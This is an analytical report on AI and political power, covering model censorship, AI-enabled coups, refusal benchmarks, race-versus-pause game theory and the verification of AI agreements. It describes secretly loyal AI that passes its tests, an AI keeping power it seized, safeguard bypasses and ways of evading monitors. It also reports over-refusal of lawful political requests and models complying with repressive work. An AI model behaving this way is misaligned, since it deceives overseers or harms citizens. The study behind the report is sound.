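The best evidence that AI helps a government suppress dissent concerns an older technology, facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

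Places that buy such systems may differ from other places in many ways, so the researchers also looked at how weather affected protests. Weather that makes protests more likely had less effect where the authorities had already bought more of the technology, which makes it more plausible that the technology itself reduced unrest. However, the unrest data came from news reports, and a local government that controls protesters more tightly may also control the news.

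The companies that won these contracts later developed more products for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Repression therefore does not necessarily hold back a country's AI industry, and it can help spread the technology to other governments. But facial recognition mostly helps police officers find people and does not replace the officers.

### Censorship inside the model

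Censors have traditionally deleted what people wrote, but an AI model can also refuse to help them write or organise. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for such refusals in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, using 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The same request appeared in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, with only the names changed.

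| Share of requests refused | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do the same for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels instead.

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism but quickly removed posts that could lead people to act together. A government can learn from criticism where it is failing, but people who organise can act on their discontent. The Chinese models' refusals partly fit this pattern. They refused 23.6% of pro-government requests that only expressed an opinion and 53.7% of those that involved organising people. For anti-government requests, the figures were 41.7% and 65.7%.

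The models therefore also refused much criticism that did not organise people. Three of the four could recognise this kind of criticism 95% of the time, so the refusals did not come from confusion. A government that relied on these models would hear less about its failures than one that relied on the earlier, more selective censorship.

The models refused less often in Chinese than in English, but they deflected more political requests (23%, compared with 2%) by giving vague answers or recommending official channels. A test that counted only outright refusals would miss these deflections.

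The experiment cannot show whether the refusals came from Chinese law, the developers' own caution or the training data. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* also found that Chinese models refused political questions substantially more often than foreign ones. But national averages depend heavily on which models are included. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, the gap between the two countries disappeared when they left out two American models. The comparison between identical requests is stronger evidence because it is not affected by some models being more cautious in general.

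Western models can also reflect foreign censorship. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. The board sent the requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when it declined to write a flyer. The board could not determine the cause, and a model's stated reason is poor evidence of why it refused.

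### Automated enforcement

Finding opponents is of limited use to a ruler who has too few people to deal with them. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 10 million residents organise protests, and a surveillance system flags 99% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people. If an officer can investigate 250 people a year, investigating everyone flagged would take about 400 officers a full year.

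Software could instead block the train tickets or bank accounts of everyone on the list at almost no cost. It would punish about 100 people by mistake for every organiser, but a ruler who cares more about fear than accuracy might accept that. No officer would meet the people on the list, so none could see that most of them had done nothing wrong.

Democracies can make the same mistake without wanting to frighten anyone. From 2016 to 2019, an Australian programme called Robodebt automatically demanded money from welfare recipients based on crude income estimates. The government later agreed to repay 470,000 wrongly claimed debts. Robodebt did not use advanced AI, but it shows how much harm an automated system can do when officials no longer check each case. It ran for more than three years even though courts and journalists could challenge it, which is often impossible in an autocracy.

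AI can replace clerks sooner than soldiers and police. Software alone can block an account, but breaking up a crowd takes people or machines at the scene, and today's drones still need people to arm, repair and move them. A ruler who could automatically cut off opponents' money and travel would need force less often but would still depend on the army in a serious crisis.

### Coups by people who control advanced AI

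Davidson and his co-authors, who work with Forethought, are mainly concerned with future AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the people most likely to use it for a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes several forms an AI-enabled coup could take. Someone could turn existing armed forces against the government, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle courts, elections and other limits on power one at a time. The report identifies three conditions that would make any of these easier.

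The first is singular loyalty, where an organisation's AI systems obey its leader above everything else. Soldiers in many countries swear to uphold a constitution, and the law often requires them to disobey plainly illegal orders. A government could give military AI a similar duty, or build it to carry out whatever the head of state commands. If it chose obedience, each soldier or official it replaced with AI would remove someone who might have refused an illegal order.

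An AI system with a secret loyalty might appear to serve the public and pass its tests, but still act for one person when the opportunity came. The head of an AI company could arrange this without the knowledge of the governments that bought the company's systems. If AI systems later did most of the work of building new ones, they could pass the loyalty on, and few people would be in a position to notice.

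The remaining condition is exclusive access, where a few people inside a company or government have far better AI than anyone else. They might use it to gain influence, money and military power until they could take over. Companies already use their strongest models before the public can, and Anthropic's pause on releases would widen this gap if the company kept improving its models internally. Giving courts, legislators and independent auditors early access would limit the gap without a public release.

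Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies enforce rules against such misuse, have their systems audited for secret loyalties and share their best models with several groups. They also want governments to oversee AI projects more closely and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. If the police, the army and the election authority all used AI from one company, a single hidden flaw could compromise all three.

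A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* warns that an AI used to seize power could keep that power for itself if it had goals of its own. The leader would have to trust the AI, because few people would remain who could keep it in check. If the AI handed the power over, this would be evidence that developers know how to make AI obedient. Reliable obedience would protect the leader from the AI, but the public needs AI that will refuse to take part in a coup.

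### Whether models refuse to help

In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 requests based on the methods of past authoritarians. Some were blunt, such as a request for a system that identifies protest organisers by their faces. Others were phrased in euphemisms, spread over a conversation, or hidden in documents or code.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of the requests, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. For example, DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests.

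These differences almost vanished when Hall asked for routine work on software plainly built for repression, and all five models nearly always complied. GPT-5.4 fixed a fault in a social credit database, and Claude added record-keeping to a program that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Repressive governments need a lot of this routine work, and a human programmer might recognise its purpose. Hall used language models to score the answers and had not yet checked the scores against human judgement, but the gap in compliance between direct requests and coding tasks is too large for small scoring errors to explain.

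*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on milder requests. It gave 12 American and 12 Chinese models 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, at scales from one person to a whole society. None specified a harmful method.

| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
| Reduce someone's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
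| Take power from someone | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a society | 41.3% |

Martorell and colleagues found that all 24 models they tested refused most often when the user wanted to take power from someone. American and Chinese models did not clearly differ, although the Chinese ones tended to refuse more. This does not contradict the findings of Liu and colleagues, because they asked about politics in a named country. Models were also more reluctant to help a user who claimed to be an AI agent, and the odds that they would refuse a request to shift power roughly doubled.

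Models refused 41.3% of the requests, so they usually helped. But a reasonable person might accept many of these requests, since politicians and companies routinely compete for power legally. The test is therefore better evidence that models distinguish between kinds of request than of how many models would assist a coup.

Models can also help a government manipulate people in another country. Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) built *InfoOps Bench* from more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states. Most of the 17 models they tested took part in such operations at least some of the time. Some toned down the false claims they received, while others invented details that made the claims more harmful.

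Developers have begun to measure such behaviour themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a score for "undermining liberal democracy", inspired by Hall's test, which covers help with coups, election tampering and political surveillance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that this later model cooperated slightly more with misuse than Claude Opus 5, and more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify. The second weakness matters because people who seize power usually claim legal authority.

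The people most able to stage a coup can also change how an AI model behaves. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian instruction in the system prompt, which companies and agencies use to set a model's behaviour, made 15 of 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States promote more authoritarian attitudes. Hall writes in the newsletter Free Systems that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards. Tests on public models are weak evidence of what a retrained version would do for its owner.

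*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) shows that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even rules that are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. Refusing more often is not always better, because a model that obeyed officials and refused to help dissidents would strengthen an existing dictatorship.

Hall also gives the case against having models judge governments at all. The same request for a scoring system could serve honest public administration or repression, and a company that decides between the two is making a decision that may belong to elected officials. This is a good reason not to refuse every doubtful request, but a weaker reason to obey orders that would remove the elected officials themselves, such as an order to stop a parliament from meeting. An AI system could refuse a short list of such orders from anyone, much as soldiers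 must refuse plainly illegal ones, and leave harder cases to the courts.

### What foreign rivals do to freedom at home

Competition with other states gives a government reasons to weaken these protections. It may keep AI work secret so that rivals cannot copy it, use emergency powers because public debate is slow, and merge several companies' projects because one site is easier to guard. Some of these reasons are good, and a country that comes under an authoritarian rival's control loses its freedom too. But secrecy means fewer people can discover a secret loyalty in an AI system, emergency powers give courts and officials less time to object, and a merged project gives its leaders exclusive access to its AI systems.

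The United States took modest steps of this kind in June 2026. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary review of new models before release and a classified process for testing their cyber abilities. On 12 June, the government restricted Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 because users had found a way around its cyber safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the restrictions ended on 30 June and that the government also limited access to GPT-5.6.

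These measures had a plausible security purpose, and the restriction on Fable 5 was short, but they show that a government can control access to a leading model within days. If the tests behind such a decision are classified, the public cannot easily tell whether the government is protecting people from hackers or keeping a useful tool from its critics. The same question arises in China, where developers have less power to object.

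Foreign rivals can also protect people from their own rulers by sheltering exiles, publishing what censors delete and offering AI that those rulers do not control. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models refused far fewer requests about political activity in China than Chinese models did. An American organiser facing a repressive government could likewise turn to Chinese models, which mostly helped with requests about a foreign democracy. Open-weight models are especially useful for this because nobody can withdraw them.

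Access to a foreign AI model gives people only limited protection against an authoritarian government. They must be able to get the model, and a government that blocks websites can also punish people for using it. Having stronger rivals nearby doesn't necessarily weaken such a government either. North Korea has had them for decades, and its people are still not free. Foreign governments sometimes support dictators who are useful against a rival, and some companies export surveillance technology that helps dictators control their people.

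Independent developers inside a country provide a more direct check, because courts, legislators and journalists can use the developers' AI to examine the government's actions. These developers can also refuse to supply a ruler, but the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic showed that even a democratic government can pressure companies that refuse. Rivalry with other countries therefore offers little protection if a government uses it to justify ending the independence of its own developers.

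### A world monopoly on AI

An international project with a monopoly on advanced AI would remove much of the pressure to race, but it might become tyrannical. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum essay, warns that central control could fix one set of values permanently and that the most ruthless people would compete to run the institution. A single error or theft could also affect the whole world. The essay concedes that a world of many AI powers also has serious dangers, including the spread of weapons and constant attempts at takeover.

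The essay also argues that concentrated power has historically accompanied totalitarianism and genocide. This history supports limits on power within states, but it is weaker evidence about a world institution, since no government has ever ruled the whole world. A better reason for concern is that a world tyranny would face no pressure from other states. Suppose a dictatorship has a 3% chance of falling each year, with two percentage points from foreign pressure and one from its own soldiers and officials. It would last 33 years on average. Without foreign pressure it would last 100 years on average, and if obedient AI also replaced the soldiers and officials, nothing in this example would end it.

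Supporters of an international project can reply that shared control would divide power instead of concentrating it. The project could stop work whenever a few of its members objected, so that no one government could direct it. How well this works depends on how many objections are needed to stop work. Suppose a project has ten members, and each has an independent 50% chance of objecting to an abuse of power and a 20% chance of objecting to legitimate work for selfish reasons.

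| Objections needed to stop the work | Chance of stopping an abuse | Chance of blocking legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 95% | 32% |
| Six | 38% | 0.6% |

A low threshold gives much better protection, but members would often obstruct useful work. Members must also be able to enforce their objections. Their votes would have no effect if the project's leaders could keep its computers running after members objected, or if its AI were secretly loyal to one of them.

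Governments in a joint AI project may also agree too easily. If they distrust one another, they have good reason to stop any member from using AI against the rest, but much less reason to object when each wants to use it against its own citizens. To protect citizens as well, some of the power to stop the project would have to belong to groups those governments do not control, such as independent courts or elected opposition parties.

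## Agreements that could hold rivals back, and how to check them

Rivals will keep a promise to slow down only if each does better by keeping it than by breaking it. They must also be able to detect a breach in time to respond, and the promise must bind enough of them that an outsider cannot take the lead. The agreements of 2026 fall well short of these conditions, but a stronger agreement would not necessarily go against any state's interest.

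### When pausing is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. "Pausing" means developing AI more slowly without that risk, and one of the two states still gets superintelligence in the end.

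A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version the loser gets nothing. Losing control costs both states *C*, whichever of them caused it. If a state wins with probability *P*, stays in control of its AI with probability *s*, and has a rival that stays in control with probability *r*, its payoff is

*P*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] − (1 − *P*)(1 − *r*)*C*.

Two equally capable states each win half the time if they act alike. In the model's main example, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

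| A state's payoff when | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is below 1.6, the states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Above 8.9, it should pause even if its rival races.

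These thresholds shift if one state is ahead. By the model's formulas, the stable outcomes are as follows.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

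A follower gains more from cutting corners than a leader does, so unequal states must fear disaster more than equal ones before both will pause (3.6 in the last row, compared with 1.6 for equals). At that level of fear, they need less trust, because the leader will pause whatever the follower does.

Sharing the prize helps a great deal. If the loser kept half of what the winner got, the two thresholds for equal states would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.3 and 3.9. Less favourable assumptions raise the lower threshold moderately, to 2.0 if a pause still leaves a 5% risk of losing control, and to 2.9 if racing carries a risk of only 5%.

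Human extinction would surely be more than three times as bad as victory would be good, so the result depends on whether governments believe disaster is a real possibility. Roussel and colleagues think this belief is spreading, citing opinion polls, the AI safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues conclude only that a moratorium may be closer to serving states' interests than people commonly assume.

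### How good the checking has to be

States in this model choose only once, so no state can catch another cheating. Suppose instead that two equal states have agreed to pause, and that if one secretly races, the other has some chance of discovering it early enough to race on equal terms. The payoffs above then determine how likely discovery must be to deter cheating.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Chance of timely discovery needed |
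|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 1 | 24% |

When *C* is above 1.6, neither state wants to cheat, but each must still be confident that the other is pausing: at least 79% sure if *C* is 2, and at least 31% sure if *C* is 4. Monitoring can therefore be less reliable when governments fear a disaster more.

Monitors also have to find a secret project in time. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, they will find it within a year 72% of the time, but within three months only 27% of the time. The same monitoring could therefore hold back a slow project but not a fast one.

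### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred name for AI. As Gan describes it, the Accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
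- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the results

The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has been described as "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

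Gan finds that the Accord would not slow the race, because it does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, and each would gain as much as before from speeding up. The Accord could still make the race safer if the audits made safety research more productive. The developers in Gan's model would respond by going faster, but this would cancel only 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

The companies do not have to publish their audits, so one company cannot use them to check that another is being careful. The Accord also covers only six companies, none of them Chinese. Its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. A law could add penalties and cover more companies, but one that only copied the four layers would still let each company choose its own speed.

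### Calls to slow the leading developers

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. An open letter signed by over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back international work on the tools that pacing would require. The emphasis on tools makes sense, because no one can enforce a limit on the pace of AI development without a way to measure that pace.

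Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. They have a point, because Gan's common rule raises the developers' joint profits, and companies that meet to agree on a slower pace could also agree to keep prices high. Gan suggests that competition law should treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

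How much a limit protects incumbents depends on its design. A ceiling on model capability holds back only the leaders, so smaller companies can catch up. An expensive licence to train large models favours incumbents, because Google can afford it more easily than a new company can. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against licensing than against a ceiling. But leaders who expect a ceiling to erase their advantage may support it less than their public statements suggest.

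### What the United States and China have agreed

American companies cannot bind Chinese ones, so a limit that covered most leading developers would need both governments to agree. Their talks have so far concerned accidents and communication. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out American controls on chip exports.

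Days later, at their summit in Washington, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They match closely, except that the US calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

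Trump's position has been inconsistent. On 2 October, a week after the summit, The Star reported that he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

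None of these agreements limits AI development or provides for inspections. An alert channel could still prevent an accidental war. Over the summer, American models got into real systems by mistake. If one of them had broken into a Chinese military network, a prompt warning might have persuaded Beijing that it was not under attack. In Chupilkin's simulated crises, war was less common when the players could send messages.

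The channel will work only if governments use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that governments have not said publicly who will staff it or what happens after an alert. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, which the Soviet Union was slow to admit, states adopted a convention specifying which nuclear accidents they must report and what information they must give. An AI channel needs similar rules, because a government has good reason to hide an incident that reveals a weakness or a secret project. It also needs officials who will answer; in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

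A treaty to slow AI would also have to address American export controls on chips, which already slow China's developers. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but China would hardly agree to a pause that kept both the controls and the lead in place.

### Pledges on nuclear weapons and other military decisions

No treaty requires human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of every action critical to a decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should control the decision itself. Russia, India and Pakistan have made their own statements, while Israel and North Korea have made none.

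The promise of November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first phrase would rule out a drone that chooses its own targets, while the second might allow thousands of such drones if a person had ordered the attack.

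Leaders have reason to keep these promises because few want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. A state is most tempted to automate nuclear launches when it expects an attack to kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation in the 1980s. By most accounts, it left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker, which would technically count as human control.

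A rival cannot check from outside whether a state is keeping a promise to leave decisions about using weapons to people. Inspectors might see a person at a console, but the software could change overnight, and the person might approve whatever it recommends. A state can make its promise more believable by building forces that do not need a quick decision, such as submarines that can survive an attack.

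### What monitors can see from outside

A limit on AI development would be easier to check than a promise about military decisions, because training the most advanced models takes a great deal of hardware. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 AI chips need 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. Satellite images can show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines on that scale. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts, so it could be hidden in an ordinary factory.

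Monitors can also count chips as they are made. A few companies produce nearly all the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan and with machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. But China increasingly makes its own AI chips, so a complete count would require monitors in Chinese factories. Even then, it would miss chips that a state had already hidden.

Neither method can show what the chips are doing. The same building could be training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

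### What inspectors and chips could prove

Inspectors could start with a register of chips and check whether the chips in a random sample are where they should be. If a state has secretly moved 1% of its chips, checking 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to reach 95%.

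They would then need to know what the registered chips had done. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training, which changes if anyone alters the model. The developer would later give inspectors its data and a list of training steps. Inspectors would repeat a small random sample of the steps and check that the results matched the fingerprints. They would have to tolerate small differences, because repeating the same training can give slightly different results.

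Chips could also enforce limits themselves. Their location is relatively easy to check, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip replies to a trusted server within two milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away. A slower reply doesn't prove the chip is farther away, since the connection may be slow. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described chips that stop working unless their licence is periodically renewed, and chips that can exchange data quickly only within a small fixed group. Such a group could run models for customers but would be too slow to train the largest ones.

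### What verification would give away

Inspections could reveal trade secrets, customers' private data and military uses of AI. A rival could use a register of chips to find which buildings to attack, which matters if states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's data centres. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips had a hidden means of tracking or disabling them, which Nvidia denied. Governments that suspect this of ordinary chips are unlikely to accept chips that openly have such a feature unless both sides can inspect the design and share control of the licences.

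The two states could jointly build a computing centre with no outside connection, where inspectors could repeat the sampled training steps and release only whether the results matched. Nuclear scientists have developed similar equipment that confirms whether an object is a warhead without revealing its design. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the shared machines.

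### How a state might cheat

The simplest way to cheat is to use unregistered chips from an old stockpile, smugglers or a secret factory. A state could also spread the work over many small sites or disguise training as running a model for customers. Disguise has become easier because in much of modern training, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for its successes, and generating those attempts looks a lot like answering users.

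Better methods also weaken any limit based on hardware. If the number of chips needed for a given capability halves every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 3,000 in five years. Monitors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, and the agreement would have to lower its limits repeatedly. If AI speeds up AI research, this could happen much sooner.

A state that cheated would have to evade several kinds of monitoring at once. Suppose satellites, chip records, inspections and informants each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret project. Together they have a 76% chance of exposing it, enough to deter even a state that saw no danger in superintelligence. But if the project uses unregistered chips at an undeclared site, chip records and inspections are useless, and the chance from satellites and informants alone is 51%. Informants may also become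 rarer as AI replaces the staff who might talk.

Verification is most promising if an agreement begins soon, while advanced AI still needs huge data centres, and if the states involved already fear a disaster. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a moratorium could fail for lack of verification even if it served both states' interests.

### Shared control

States could avoid some of these problems by building the most advanced AI together. In *Multinational AGI Consortium*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed giving one international body the exclusive right to develop such AI and having member states ban this work everywhere else. Members could watch the shared project from inside, but they would still need to search for secret projects outside it.

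The first step is the hardest. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to place dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. But it would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and stop developing its own. The Soviet Union refused. An American offer to share control of AI would face the same difficulty, because Chinese leaders would fear giving up their projects before the United States had given up its lead. The states could hand over control in small steps and check each one before taking the next, but this would be slow.

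Smaller groups have managed to share sensitive technology. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and their company, Urenco, still operates. But in the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs that helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. A stolen AI model would be easier to use than those designs, because the thief would only have to copy and run it.

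### Rules for AI agents that meet

Even if states never agree to slow down, they could agree on how their AI agents should behave when they encounter each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for warships in 1972. Their Incidents at Sea Agreement required crews to signal their intentions and forbade them to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, but it did not limit the number of ships. A similar agreement for AI agents could forbid them to probe networks that control nuclear weapons, and require them to stop and report if they entered one by accident.

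Such rules need a way to tell whom each agent acts for. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, with information attached about the system and its record of incidents. A digital signature from the agent's principal would make the identifier hard to forge. A bank's agent could then refuse to deal with agents without identifiers, and a government alerted to a runaway agent could check which activity on its networks came from that agent.

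Identifiers for AI agents cannot stop deliberate attacks, because a spy agency would not attach one to its hacking tools. They help with accidents, and when a third party tries to make one state's agent look like another's. They could also help an authoritarian government trace what its citizens' agents do. To limit this, an identifier could prove that someone is responsible for an agent while keeping that person's name sealed until a court orders its release. This protects people only where courts are independent.

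After an incident, someone also has to stop the agents involved. The operator can revoke an agent's access to money, computers and networks, and other companies can block its identifier, but a copy that has escaped to an unknown server may keep running. When agents of two rival states are reacting to each other, neither state will want to stop its own first, so the two could agree in advance on a signal that pauses both sets of agents at once. Each state would want proof that the other's agents had stopped, and could get some by watching its own networks, where a pause in their activity would be visible within seconds.
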